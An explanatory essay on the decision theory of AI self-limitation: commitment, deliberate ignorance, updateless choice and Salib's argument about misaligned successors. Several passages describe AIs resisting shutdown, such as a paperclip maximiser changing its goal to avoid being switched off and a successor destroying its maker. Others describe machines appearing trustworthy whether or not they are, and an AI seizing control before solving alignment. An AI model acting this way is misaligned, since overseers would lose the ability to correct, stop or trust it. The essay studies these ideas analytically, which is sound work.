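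An agent can be easy to understand without being weak, since a program with clear code can be as capable as one with messy code. A capable agent can also leave a single deal to a short program that its partner can read in full. For instance, the maximiser might let a ten-line program release payment when a shipment of steel arrives, and use its general planner for everything else.

The arrangement fails if the planner can override the ten-line program, because the supplier then has to predict what the planner will do. That may be impossible if the planner is very complicated, so the maximiser may have to simplify its whole mind to get the deal. Suppose the steel is worth 10 million paperclips, and simplifying would lose the maximiser 4 million elsewhere. It should simplify if it has no other way to reassure the supplier. But if it could pay a neutral party 100,000 paperclips to hold the payment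 until the steel arrived, it should do that instead and keep its planner as it is.

### Changing the goal instead

Rivals who fear a capable AI usually fear what it will do with its intelligence, so it could reassure them by changing its goal while staying just as intelligent. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser that reaches roughly human-level intelligence. Its programmers worry that it will one day turn them into paperclips, and they are tempted to switch it off. A promise to spare them would be worthless, because the AI would break it once it no longer feared being switched off. So it changes its goal to give equal weight to paperclips and to what its programmers want. It expects to make more paperclips this way than if they switched it off, so the change serves its original goal.

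Miller and colleagues explain why the machine in the story changes its goal instead of just behaving well towards the programmers to get more paperclips. The programmers respond to the goal itself, so good behaviour won't satisfy them if they can see that the old goal is still there. Capability can work the same way. If rivals respond to what a machine *could* do, leaving its weapons unused won't reassure them.

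Miller and colleagues give three conditions that would account for most such goal changes. The AI must expect that adopting the new goal will serve its old one better, it must care how others treat it, and others must be able to observe its goal at least in part. An AI that quickly became the most powerful agent in existence would not meet these conditions, because it would have nobody to placate, and so it would have no reason to weaken itself for that purpose either.

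Later in the story, groups of very intelligent machines form alliances. As each machine becomes smarter, its allies expect it to find better ways of betraying them. Each one spends much of its new wealth on finding changes to its goals that will make it seem trustworthy, whether or not it is. The machines don't agree to be less smart, though this would be a natural point to do so.

Although this is fiction, it suggests a serious alternative to self-limitation. A machine that adopts part of its neighbours' goals can keep all its intelligence and still use some of it for paperclips. In the earlier example, suppose this change cut the strong agent's chance of achieving its original goal, if not attacked, from 0.9 to 0.7, and that rivals who could verify the change attacked only 5 per cent of the time. The agent's overall chance of success would be 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665, compared with 0.57 if it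 weakened itself.

Which of the two is better depends largely on what others can observe. Rivals may be able to count a machine's computers or measure its electricity use without knowing how to read its goals, so they could verify that it was weaker but not that it was kinder. Miller and colleagues suggest that AIs might adopt goals that are easy to check, or submit to a trusted program that reads their code and reveals only their goals. If neither method were available, weakness might be the only reassurance a machine could offer.

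Merely being able to weaken itself could also put an AI under pressure to do so. Miller and colleagues imagine a spell you could cast on yourself before a trial or a first date that everyone knew would force you to tell the truth. If you didn't cast it, people would trust you less than if no such spell existed. Similarly, if AIs could easily and visibly give up dangerous abilities, one that kept them would look as if it meant to use them.

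### When a real loss is worth making

Self-limitation can change how others behave only if they know about it. Schelling called a commitment that the other side can't see and understand "a needless surrender of flexibility". An AI that secretly halved its reasoning power to calm its rivals would face just as many attacks and be less able to respond to them.

The loss must also last as long as others have reason to care about it. Schelling noted that the seller of the house could offer the third person a modest sum to cancel the buyer's bet, so a contract may bind less firmly than it seems to. The buyer could make this harder by betting with many people at once. A machine that has destroyed its own abilities might likewise be able to buy them back or rebuild them. The drug in Parfit's example wears off, but the robber will be gone by then. An AI that feared its rivals for centuries would need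 the loss to last that long, and the benefit would have to be correspondingly large.

Timing matters too. Schelling pointed out that if two negotiators bargain by letter, each may sign a final offer before hearing from the other, and then neither can accept the other's offer. Similarly, a machine that weakens itself after its rivals have irrevocably decided to attack only makes itself easier to destroy.

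Even if a visible, lasting and timely loss would help, the agent should check whether a smaller sacrifice would help as much. Suppose the strong agent could give its rivals a switch that shut down its weapons. If this reduced its chance of success only from 0.9 to 0.85, and the rivals then attacked 10 per cent of the time, its overall chance would be 0.85 × 0.9 = 0.765, much better than the 0.57 it could get from general weakness. Contracts, hostages and payments held by a neutral party may work similarly. If the agent will meet the same partners many times, it may need none of these, because it will keep its word to protect its reputation. Miller and colleagues add that reputation would matter less among machines that could rewrite their goals, since a machine caught breaking its word could win back trust by modifying itself.

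These narrower measures need someone to enforce them, or at least a definite list of what the rivals fear. They do little to reassure rivals who fear an agent's ingenuity. Rivals who hold the switch to a superintelligent machine's weapons may still worry that it will build new ones, hire someone else to fight for it, or talk them into giving the switch back. A clever agent could get around many other specific restrictions just as easily. Giving up general intelligence therefore makes the most sense when rivals fear plans they can't foresee, can measure the agent's intelligence but not its goals, and have no court to appeal to if it breaks its word.

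## Can it pay to know or think less?

Even an agent with no rivals may be unable to rely on its own later choices. The standard argument for capability assumes that the agent will later carry out the plan it now judges best, and so does Good's proof that free information can't lower expected utility. If the agent would later act badly on a piece of information, it may be better off without it.

*The Zoo of Models of Deliberate Ignorance*, by Trimmer, McElreath and colleagues, examines why people turn down free information. Standard economic models can't explain this, so the paper considers which of their assumptions fails. Some people don't want to know a fact, such as the ending of a murder mystery, because knowing it would spoil their enjoyment. Others don't want to use a fact, because they expect to act badly on it. A paperclip maximiser has no enjoyment to protect, so any reason it had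 to avoid a fact would concern how it, or someone else, would act on that fact.

### Paying to stay ignorant

In a game that Gallow calls Pay for Ignorance, Sia, his superintelligent agent, wants only paperclips. Yesterday a predictor analysed her program to work out whether she would hand over 1 paperclip at the end of the game. If it foresaw that she would, it gave her 100 paperclips in advance. Today she makes two choices. She can first pay 90 paperclips or keep them. If she keeps them, the predictor tells her what it predicted, and if she pays, it tells her nothing. She then decides whether to hand over the 1 paperclip. The predictor is never wrong, and Sia knows all the rules. Her possible totals are:

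| | Predictor foresaw that she would pay 1 | Predictor foresaw that she wouldn't |
|---|---|---|
| Pays 90, then pays 1 | 9 | −91 |
| Pays 90, then refuses | 10 | −90 |
| Keeps the 90, then pays 1 | 99 | −1 |
| Keeps the 90, then refuses | 100 | 0 |

Sia follows *evidential decision theory*, so she picks the act she would be most pleased to learn she had picked. If she reaches the last choice without knowing the prediction, she pays, because if she learned she would pay, she could infer that she already had the 100 paperclips, and if she learned she would refuse, she could infer that she had none. But if she already knows the prediction, paying gives her no further good news and loses her a paperclip, so she refuses.

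A sophisticated agent plans by predicting its own later choices and working backwards from them. If Sia doesn't pay the 90, she will hear the prediction and then refuse to pay the 1. The predictor will have foreseen this, so she will end with 0. If she pays the 90, she won't hear the prediction, will pay the 1, and will end with 100 − 90 − 1 = 9. She therefore pays the 90.

A resolute agent, which picks the best overall plan and sticks to it, keeps the 90 and pays the 1 even after hearing the prediction. The predictor foresees this too, so the agent ends with 99. A sophisticated Sia can see that this plan is better, but she knows she would abandon it.

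Good's theorem doesn't cover this game, because it assumes that each possible result of an observation has the same probability whether or not the agent makes the observation. Let $p$ be the probability that the predictor foresaw payment. If Sia keeps the 90 paperclips, hears the prediction and refuses to pay the 1, she can expect $100p$ paperclips. If she could stay ignorant for free, and paid the 1, she could expect $100p - 1$. For any fixed $p$, then, hearing the prediction leaves her one paperclip better off. But in this game $p$ is 0 if she will hear the prediction and 1 if she won't.

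Sia only declines to hear the news, so she ends up no less capable. She would have a reason to limit herself if she couldn't avoid the news. Suppose the predictor publishes its prediction in a cipher that Sia reads as easily as plain text. She will end with no paperclips if she keeps her code-breaking skill and 99 if she deletes it first, so she should delete it unless it is worth more than 99 paperclips elsewhere. Trimmer and colleagues likewise note that avoiding information can make sense when an agent can't switch off the processes that would use it.

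Few agents will ever meet a predictor that is never wrong. But information can also do harm in more ordinary situations.

### News that ruins a trade

Suppose two farmers would each harvest 100 sacks of grain, but a storm will destroy one of the harvests, with each equally likely to be hit. An extra sack matters less to a farmer who already has plenty, so let each farmer's utility be the square root of her number of sacks. If they don't share, each has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If they agree to split the surviving harvest equally, each is certain to get 50 sacks, for a utility of about 7.07.

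Now suppose a forecaster announces which farm the storm will hit before the farmers have made the agreement. The lucky farmer no longer has any reason to share, so one farmer gets 100 sacks and the other gets none. Before the announcement, each farmer's expected utility is therefore only 5, the same as the utility of 25 sacks. So each would give up as many as 25 of her 50 sacks to keep the forecaster quiet.

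The economist Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, showed that everyone in a market can be better off knowing less. If people dislike risk and own different things, early public news adds the risk of losing out to their neighbours. He concluded that they would pay an informed outsider to withhold the news until they had traded. When people also produce things, the news may help them invest in the right ones, a benefit to weigh against the harm.

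The farmers' case breaks the assumption that learning a fact doesn't affect how well each act would turn out, because an offer to share works before the forecast but fails after it. The failure involves another person's choice, but it also involves a later self abandoning an earlier plan. Both farmers would choose to share if they could settle the matter before the forecast, but whichever one is spared will change her mind.

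The value of news depends on who hears it. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, people trade claims to corn that pay out only in certain conditions. If one trader alone knows that his 80 claims on one condition are worthless, he can sell them at the old price of 0.5 each and spend the 40 he receives on 133 claims that he knows will pay out. His private knowledge is valuable to him because the other traders don't know he has it.

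If they did know, they might refuse to trade. Suppose one farmer can forecast storms and her neighbour knows it. She will want to share only when the storm is heading for her own farm, so her neighbour should turn down any offer she makes, and both are back to an expected utility of 5. She could restore the trade by visibly destroying her weather instruments, which would be worth up to 25 sacks to her for that year's harvest alone. Politicians do something similar when they put their investments in a blind trust, which Trimmer and colleagues describe as arguably a signal to voters that they won't act out of self-interest.

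But the farmer would do better to sign a binding agreement with her neighbour in the spring, before anyone can forecast the storm, because she can then keep her instruments. Hirshleifer found that people who have already reached their best positions through trade have no such reason to oppose the news.

A paperclip maximiser might not care if news destroys its insurance. It values each paperclip equally, so a guaranteed 50 paperclips and an even chance of 100 or none are equally good to it. Losing insurance matters to agents whose goals have diminishing returns.

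### A less patient later self

In *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, Carrillo and Mariotti (2000) consider someone who can find out for free how much an enjoyable product will harm him later. His preferences are *time-inconsistent*, meaning he ranks the same options differently as they get closer.

Suppose that on Monday a man can read a report on how harmful a dessert is. On Tuesday he will decide whether to eat it, for a pleasure worth 10, and any harm will follow on Wednesday. The harm is equally likely to be 8, 14 or 44. On any given day, he gives everything later half the weight of what happens that day. On Monday the pleasure and the harm are both in the future, so he weighs them equally and wants to eat the dessert only if the harm is 8. On Tuesday the pleasure is immediate, so he will eat it if half the harm is less than 10.

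If he hasn't read the report, he will expect a harm of 22 on Tuesday. He will count only half of this, 11, which is still more than the dessert's benefit of 10, so he will skip the dessert and end up with 0. If he has read it, he will eat the dessert when the harm is 8, for a net gain of 2, or 14, for a net loss of 4, and skip it when the harm is 44. His average result is then (2 − 4 + 0) / 3, or about −0.67, so on Monday he should throw the report away unread.

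Small changes to the figures reverse this. If the middle harm were 11 instead of 14, he would still skip the dessert if he hadn't read the report, but reading the report would give him an average of about 0.33. So he should read it, even though he will sometimes misuse what he learns.

The man's case violates the assumption that an agent will later choose the act that is best by his present standards. It doesn't violate the assumption that an agent updates correctly, since he draws the right conclusions from the report. Carrillo and Mariotti's problem is harder than the dessert example, because their agent can't commit to stop learning or to consume less. They prove that he may still stop before he knows everything, even though further evidence is free. When he does, they say, each of his successive selves is better off than if he had learned the whole truth.

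But avoiding information can also serve a person's impatient present self at the expense of his future self. *Strategic self-ignorance* reports an experiment with restaurant-style meals in which 58 per cent of subjects ignored free information about calories. This led those most at risk to eat significantly more. The paper interprets their ignorance as an excuse to overindulge.

An AI need not have this conflict. The maximiser will want paperclips as much tomorrow as it does today. An AI that had the man's impatience and could edit its own code would do better to build a successor with consistent preferences than to hide reports from itself. That successor could read the report and eat the dessert only when the harm was 8.

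Information can also mislead an agent that doesn't reason well enough to use it. Trimmer and colleagues give the example of managing a salmon fishery, where a realistic biological model has many unknown quantities. People with too little data to estimate them all might make better decisions with a simpler model that leaves some information out. But someone who knew how unreliable the estimates were could keep all the data and give the doubtful parts little weight, so in this case improving the agent's reasoning would help more than limiting its information.

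### Committing before thinking

An agent that is still thinking may lose out to one that has already decided. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that this can push agents to commit themselves before they understand what they are doing.

His argument concerns agents that choose only by the expected consequences of their acts and don't care how they came to face their present options. Such an agent will threaten others if it expects them to give in without retaliating. Unless it cares enough about its reputation, it will also give in to a credible threat, because by then resisting would only make things worse. Among such agents, whoever commits first can largely control what the others do, like a driver who throws out her steering wheel in a game of chicken.

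Committing "first" here means committing before learning of the other agent's commitment, regardless of which came earlier in time. An agent might learn of the other's commitment by reasoning alone, for instance by simulating the other's program, and would then give in just as if it had watched the other commit. Predicting an opponent's actions can therefore be a disadvantage, and an agent that couldn't do it would be harder to coerce. Schelling's adversary who is too unintelligent to understand a threat has the same advantage.

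Suppose two agents must divide 100 tonnes of steel. If both think the matter through before making demands, they take 50 each. If one commits to demanding 90 while the other is still thinking, the other settles for 10. If both commit to demanding 90, they fight and the steel is lost. Each gains by committing early if the other will wait.

In one equilibrium of this game, each agent commits early with probability 0.8. Committing early then yields an average of 18 tonnes (0.2 × 90), and so does waiting (0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 10), so neither agent can do better by changing its strategy. Both commit early 64 per cent of the time, in which case they get nothing. If neither agent could commit before it finished thinking, each would get 50 tonnes.

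An agent might protect itself by committing never to give in to bullying, but Kokotajlo gives an example of how this can go wrong too. Two AIs think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts it as bullying to demand more than the *Nash bargaining solution*, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution*, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have got. Years later they meet, find that their commitments conflict, and go to war.

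These standards can differ a lot. Suppose the first AI can receive up to 50 units while the second still gets 100, and beyond that the second loses two units for each extra unit the first gets. The product of their gains is greatest when the first gets 50 and the second gets 100. Since each could get at most 100, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives them 66.7 each. If the first AI will fight rather than accept less than 66.7, and the second will fight rather than accept less than 100, no division satisfies both, even though each asks only for what it considers fair.

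Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent machines might make such an obvious mistake, because the pressure to commit comes early, when an agent knows less and may not yet have thought of the danger. He accepts that brutal threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people, but expects AIs to have fewer restraints. They could make a devastating commitment just by altering their code, others might find it easier to believe than a person's, and some AIs might be too powerful for their victims to punish. He doesn't claim that disaster is the default outcome, and he isn't certain that the problem is a big one.

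The post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed that a superintelligence could resist this kind of influence by not simulating the other side until it had made its own commitment. This is also deliberate ignorance, and it doesn't stop two agents from committing to incompatible demands. Within days, the post's author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument and then claimed only that the method could keep a *small* overlap between the two sides' demands from escalating.

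The ability to commit can also prevent conflict. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives the example of an AI that cooperates only with others committed to the same strategy, much like the programs that cooperate with exact copies of themselves. An agent can adopt this strategy early without locking in a demand that the other side might reject.

### Keeping to the plan instead

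An agent that can trust itself has much less need for ignorance. In each of the earlier examples, it can hear the news and still do what it would have chosen beforehand. The farmers would also have to trust each other to share.

| | Informed, with no commitment | Ignorant | Informed, and keeps to the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sia's paperclips | 0 | 9, after paying 90 | 99 |
| Each farmer's expected utility | 5 | 7.07 | 7.07 |
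| The man's average result from the dessert | −0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |

The man in the dessert example would gain most clearly from being able to keep to a plan. By throwing the report away, he avoids eating the dessert when the harm is 14, but he also misses it when the harm is only 8. If he could trust himself to follow Monday's plan, he could read the report and eat the dessert only when the harm is 8.

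An agent that isn't naturally resolute may be able to bind itself, which Gallow compares to Ulysses having himself tied to the mast. If Sia could buy a device that forced her to pay the 1 paperclip, she would end up with 99 paperclips minus the device's price. She should prefer the device to paying for ignorance if it costs less than 90.

The device would remove only her option to refuse one payment, whereas deleting her code-breaking skill would make her worse at every task that used it.

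*Updateless decision theory* goes further than resolute choice. An updateless agent picks a policy $\pi$, a rule that assigns an act to everything it might observe, by how good that policy looked before it observed anything:

$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{w} P_0(w \mid \pi)\, U(w)$$

Here $w$ is a possible course of events, $U(w)$ is its utility, and $P_0(w \mid \pi)$ is the probability the agent would have given $w$ at the outset if it followed policy $\pi$. In Pay for Ignorance, the policy of keeping the 90 and always paying the 1 scores 99, more than any other policy, because $P_0$ reflects the predictor's response.

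Resolute and updateless agents act differently when they have had no chance to plan. Suppose we put Sia straight into the last stage of the game and tell her the prediction. Gallow points out that a resolute Sia would refuse to pay the 1, because she never made a plan to pay it. An updateless Sia would pay anyway, because paying is part of the policy she would have chosen at the start.

### The successor a causal agent would build

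Neither form of planning helps every agent. *Causal decision theory*, a rival to evidential decision theory, judges an act only by what it causes. Gallow explains in *The Causal Decision Theorist’s Guide to Managing the News* that causal theorists think you should do your best to improve the world you find yourself in. They accuse evidential theorists of "managing the news", or choosing acts for the good news they give even when those acts make things worse.

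The usual test case is Newcomb's problem, which has the same structure as Sia's last choice when she doesn't know the prediction. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1 million or nothing. It can take the opaque box alone or take both. A reliable predictor has put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone. A causal agent reasons that it can't change what is already in the box, so it takes both and usually gets $1,000. An evidential agent takes only the opaque box and usually gets $1 million.

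In Pay for Ignorance, a causal Sia would refuse to pay the 1 whether or not she knew the prediction, so she would keep the 90 and end with 0. A resolute plan wouldn't help her, because no plan she makes today can affect yesterday's prediction.

A causal agent can influence *future* predictions, though. Suppose she can write a successor at seven o'clock, and a predictor will scan the successor's code at eight before filling the boxes. Her choice of code now causes the prediction. A successor that takes both boxes will get $1,000, and one that takes only the opaque box will get $1 million, so she writes the one that takes only the opaque box. That successor can't be a causal agent, because a causal agent would take both boxes once the predictor had filled them.

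Now suppose the predictor based its prediction on a scan of the original agent at six o'clock. Nothing written at seven can affect that prediction, and a successor that takes both boxes gets $1,000 more whatever they contain, so the causal agent wants its successor to take both. Arbital's *Son of CDT* describes this design, which acts as though it controls things logically correlated with its choices, but only those causally downstream of its own creation. Any agents this successor builds will use the time of the original rewrite as the cutoff.

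When the causal agent builds this successor, it changes its decision rule without giving up capability, so this isn't self-limitation. The successor may look like a weaker mind because it turns down money that a causal agent would take, but it can know as much and reason as fast as its maker. It also does better whenever someone predicts its choices after its creation.

Philosophers disagree about whether the change makes the agent more rational. A causal theorist can see it, like the drug in Parfit's robbery, as a rational way to make oneself act irrationally. On this view, the successor still makes a mistake when it leaves the $1,000 behind, but its maker was right to build it because the predictor rewards that mistake.

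A critic will answer that a theory of rational choice shouldn't lead its followers to replace it. This requirement is too strong in general, because any theory would fail it if someone offered a large enough prize for abandoning the theory. If a millionaire paid agents to decide everything by tossing coins, that wouldn't show that tossing coins was rational. But Newcomb's predictor responds only to which boxes an agent will take, whatever theory the agent follows. The causal theorist therefore can't complain that the predictor is punishing people for believing in causal decision theory.

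Causal theorists can appeal to the principle that you shouldn't choose an act if you know it would leave you worse off than some identifiable alternative. In Newcomb's problem, taking only the opaque box breaks this principle, because taking both would always give you $1,000 more. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* recounts how the philosopher Arif Ahmed uses this principle against them. He argues that whatever supports the principle for single acts also supports it for sequences of acts. He describes a version of Newcomb's problem with a further choice after the boxes, in which causal decision theory recommends a sequence that breaks the principle.

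A causal theorist could reply that nobody chooses a whole sequence of decisions at once, since an agent deciding now doesn't control its later decisions. But an agent that writes its own successor can settle many later decisions at once. It expects the new design to achieve more of its present goal, so by that standard the change is a gain. Whether the successor is also more rational depends on whether we apply that word to single acts or to whole policies, but we can predict what the agent would build without settling this.

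### The trouble with keeping to a plan

Opponents of resolute choice object that it makes an agent do things it knows are pointless. When Sia hands over her 1 paperclip, she already knows what the predictor did, and paying won't change it. Her only reason to pay is that she planned to earlier, and she cares about paperclips, not plans. A defender can reply that agents who reason like this end with 0, while those who keep to the plan end with 99. According to Gallow, if Sia pays neither the 90 nor the 1, her mistake on the sophisticated view was keeping the 90, and on the resolute view it was refusing to pay the 1.

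A resolution is also useless if the agent won't keep it. An AI might write a resolution into its code, but if its later self can rewrite the code, it can also drop the resolution. To prevent this, the AI may have to give up its ability to edit that part of itself, which could be a serious loss if the resolution turned out to be wrong. If an agent can't bind itself, its only remaining remedy may be to avoid the information.

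Another problem for updateless agents is that their policies are only as good as their initial beliefs. Suppose a rival demands 40 of the maximiser's 100 tonnes of steel. If the maximiser gives in, it keeps 60. If it refuses, it keeps 100 when the rival backs down and nothing when the rival attacks. At the outset, the maximiser believes that 90 per cent of rivals would back down, so it expects a policy of always refusing to yield 0.9 × 100 = 90 tonnes on average. If only half would actually back down, the policy yields an average of 50 tonnes, less than the 60 it would keep by giving in.

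The maximiser could add an exception to its policy and give in when it has strong evidence that a rival will attack. But rivals who knew about the exception would have a reason to supply that evidence by committing to attack. If they all did so, the maximiser would keep only 60 tonnes each time. The more its policy responds to what it learns about its rivals, the more they can gain by controlling what it learns.

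Updatelessness doesn't end commitment races either. If two updateless agents each start out believing the other will yield, both may adopt a policy of demanding 90 of the 100 tonnes, and neither will back down on discovering the mistake. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once, and argues that agents have strong incentives to do it as soon as possible. One reason to hurry, as the causal agent's successor shows, is that the rewrite can't influence any prediction someone has already made.

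A real agent can't work out all the consequences of a policy before adopting it, so it has to decide how long to think first. Others may commit before it does if it waits, but if it hurries, it may bind itself to a policy that a little more thought would have ruled out. Kokotajlo recalls that when he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and says he is now glad he had no way to bind himself to it.

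## Would an agent distrust a smarter successor?

An agent that builds a smarter successor benefits only if the successor shares the agent's goals. The standard argument for increasing capability assumes it will. AI safety researchers call the challenge of ensuring this the *successor alignment problem*. *Successor alignment*, by elifland and niplav, defines it as the problem AIs need to solve to build more capable successors that are aligned to them.

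In a paper he first posted in May 2023, Salib argued that most AIs able to improve themselves would have good reason not to. He knew of one earlier academic work on the idea, by the economist Joshua Gans. Gans's models assumed that an AI could improve itself only by building narrow systems specialised in gaining power, and that it could never solve alignment. Salib tried to avoid both assumptions. He argued that a capable AI would have reason to fear a smarter successor, that it would probably recognise the danger before it knew how to remove it, and that AIs could coordinate to refrain from self-improvement.

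### An AI has an alignment problem too

People worry about building very capable AI because such a system could have almost any goal, would find power useful for most goals, and may not end up with the goal its makers intended. Salib points out that none of these reasons depends on the maker being human. Suppose the paperclip maximiser builds a stronger machine to collect steel, and the steel collector starts dismantling the maximiser's hardware. When the maximiser tries to switch it off, the steel collector destroys the maximiser, because it can't collect steel once it has been switched off.

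Giving the successor a copy of the maximiser's own goal doesn't solve the problem if that goal refers to the agent that has it. If a machine that wants only the paperclips *it* makes copies that goal into a successor, the successor will want only the paperclips the successor makes. The two will compete for the same steel, and the successor will be better at it. Salib expects such goals to be common, because rewarding a machine whenever anyone in the world made a paperclip would teach it very little. A maximiser that cares about the total number of paperclips, whoever makes them, can copy its goal without creating this conflict.

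The two machines could also share a single scoring program, so that whatever raises one machine's score raises the other's. Salib replies that training a machine to score well may not make it want a high score. Researchers have found AIs that learned to pursue something that merely accompanied reward in training, which they call *goal misgeneralisation*. In one experiment, they trained an AI to open locked chests, each of which used up a key. There were always more chests than keys during training, so the AI learned to collect every key. When the researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected them all before opening the last chest, though half were useless.

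Suppose that a machine's trainers rewarded it for making paperclips, but it came to want to bend metal into the shape of a paperclip. It trains a successor with the same scoring program. The successor discovers that casting paperclips is faster than bending them, scores higher, and comes to want to cast them. Despite the higher score, this is a disaster for the first machine, because the successor will use the world's metal for something the first machine doesn't care about.

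Salib thinks this will be the normal result of training. Many goals correlate with the intended one during training, so a learner will probably find one of those first. Concrete goals are also easier to plan for, as thinking about food helps you decide what to do in the morning far more than thinking about how many descendants you will have. And trainers tend to discard any system that visibly pursues the score itself, since it is likely to cheat. If Salib is right, the machine can't simply copy its real goal into the successor, because that goal is spread across billions of numbers that no one, including the machine, can yet interpret.

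### Safer ways to become smarter

Critics answered that an AI can become far more capable without training a new mind. It could buy faster processors, gather more information, or build narrow tools for particular jobs. Salib had already called better hardware a "relatively limited and low-risk" improvement. But he thought an AI might need its own chip factory to get it, which people might notice. He also thought that speed alone could change what a mind cares about. For example, a copy of a human brain running at enormous speed would find the physical world very slow and awkward, and might come to want different things. Replying on the AI Alignment Forum as petersalib, he agreed that some improvements carry less risk, but doubted that they would transform what an AI can do.

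This concession narrows his conclusion considerably, because an AI that multiplies its computing power has become more capable in any ordinary sense. His argument still gives an AI a reason to avoid changes that might alter its goals. Those changes include retraining but perhaps not much else.

An AI could also run many exact copies of itself. Salib objects that large groups, such as governments and companies, often act in ways their members don't want, and that copies with self-centred goals would become rivals. The AI could reduce the first danger by deleting each copy after a single task and never letting copies make further copies, so that none had long to change. But a copy that wants *itself* to bend metal has a reason to resist deletion, so this approach works best for AIs that don't mind which copy achieves the goal.

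Backups would only partly protect an AI's goal when it modifies itself. The AI might change itself a little at a time, test the result, and restore the old version if its goal had shifted. But Salib argues that a successor with a new goal would want to keep that goal, so it wouldn't agree to go back. An unchanged copy could hold the power to restore the old version, but it would have to notice the shift and then overrule a smarter machine. Both would be easier if each change were small.

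A simple goal may be easier to pass on than a complicated one. "As many paperclips as possible" takes one line to write, while nobody has managed to write down everything that people value. If this matters, Salib's argument restrains the wrong machines, because a paperclip maximiser could improve itself at once without risking its goal, while an AI that shared human values would have to hold back. But the metal-bending machine had a simple scoring program, and a high score was not its goal. Even an AI with a simple goal has to find that goal in itself before it can write it into another machine.

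Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a possible way around this in *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, part of the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An AI produced by today's methods might work out how to make a much more comprehensible AI that could understand itself. The first AI would have to convey its goal only once, since later generations could copy it. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect AIs that can improve themselves to fix whatever the AIs themselves see as flaws. An AI might, for example, replace a drive like curiosity with an efficient calculation of what information is worth. The successor's motives would then differ from its maker's, but in a way its maker approved of.

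An AI may also find it easier to align a successor than humans find it to align an AI, even if both face the same kind of problem. One reply to the essay *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* points out that an AI could have both itself and the process that created it as programs that it can run, study and alter. The AI also knows that this process produces at least one mind with its goals, so running it again with modest changes may well produce something similar. Humans trying to align an AI have no such starting point.

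### Which ability comes first?

Salib's second claim concerns when an AI would gain three abilities: improving itself, seeing the danger of a misaligned successor, and aligning a successor. These abilities could emerge in six different orders.

| Order in which the abilities emerge | What the AI does | Salib's initial estimate of the danger to humans |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, see the danger, align | Improves, pauses when it sees the danger, and resumes once it can align successors | Moderate |
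| Improve, align, see the danger | Improves without pausing | High |
| See the danger, improve, align | Waits until it can align successors | Low |
| See the danger, align, improve | Waits until it can improve itself | Low |
| Align, see the danger, improve | Improves as soon as it can | High |
| Align, improve, see the danger | Improves as soon as it can | High |

Salib thinks the third order is by far the most likely, because he expects easier abilities to emerge first. To see the danger of improving itself, an AI needs to know that it has goals and that a smarter system might have different ones. To improve itself on purpose, it also needs to know a great deal about machine learning. Alignment should be harder still, since there seem to be many more ways to build a capable AI than to build one that is both capable and aligned. Someone looking for a way to build an aligned AI would probably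 find many ways to build capable but unaligned ones first.

He finds the same ranking among people. Ordinary filmgoers understood the danger in *Terminator 2*, only a few specialists can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. GPT-4, the leading model at the time, could explain the danger but wasn't very good at machine learning research.

He predicted from this that AI progress would level off at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way", because AIs at that level would understand the danger but still be unable to remove it. He made a more modest claim on Lawfare's podcast, where he said that if AIs learn to see the danger first, the risk from repeated self-improvement should be "somewhat lower" than in the standard story.

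Salib also argues that three of the other orders would be good news. If AIs learned to align successors before they could improve themselves, alignment would have to be easier than improving AI. Humans can already improve AI, so they would probably solve alignment soon too. But aligning a successor with an AI is a different problem from aligning an AI with humans. An AI that can rerun its own training might find it easy to make successors that share its goal, even if that goal is bad for humans, while humans still struggled to make AIs that share theirs.

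His ranking also assumes that self-improvement is deliberate. A system could try thousands of changes and keep the ones that scored best without ever considering its goals. Salib treats unplanned improvement as a fluke. He agrees that a narrow system with no awareness of its goals could be very dangerous if people used it to improve AI, but he doesn't count that as self-improvement.

In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) describes asking an ordinary commercial AI to train a language model from scratch. The AI did so after a single prompt, and when he asked it to improve the model, it tested all kinds of changes. The new model was far too weak to threaten the AI that built it, so this doesn't test Salib's prediction. But it suggests that AIs may do much of the work of building other AIs simply because someone asks them to.

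Even if AIs did pause, they might still be dangerous. In a story from Yudkowsky and Soares's book, an AI becomes capable enough to threaten humanity before it has solved its own alignment problem. Such an AI could take control first and work on alignment afterwards, when nobody could rush it.

### How confident must the agent be?

An agent that follows expected utility doesn't need to have solved alignment before it improves itself. It needs only a good enough chance that the successor will share its goal. Suppose that staying as it is would be worth 40 to the agent, a stronger successor with the same goal would be worth 90, and a stronger successor with a different goal would be worth nothing. If $p$ is the probability that the successor shares the goal, the agent should build it when

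$$90p + 0 \times (1-p) > 40$$

which means that $p$ must exceed 40/90, or about 0.44. In general, if staying is worth $s$, an aligned successor $a$ and a misaligned one $m$, with $s$ between $m$ and $a$, the agent should improve itself when

$$p > \frac{s-m}{a-m}$$

The threshold depends heavily on the agent's situation:

| Situation | Staying | Aligned successor | Misaligned successor | Threshold |
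|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 40 | 90 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Rivals will soon overtake the agent | 10 | 90 | 0 | 0.11 |
| A misaligned successor would still partly serve the goal | 40 | 90 | 20 | 0.29 |
| The agent has almost achieved its goal | 85 | 90 | 0 | 0.94 |
| A successor could achieve vastly more | 40 | 9,000,000 | 0 | 0.000004 |

Rivals greatly weaken the case for caution. If humans or other AIs will build something stronger anyway, the agent can't preserve its current value of 40 by refusing to build a successor. In the table, rivals reduce only the value of staying. If they also cut the value of an aligned successor from 90 to 60, the threshold rises from 0.11 to 0.17, still well below 0.44.

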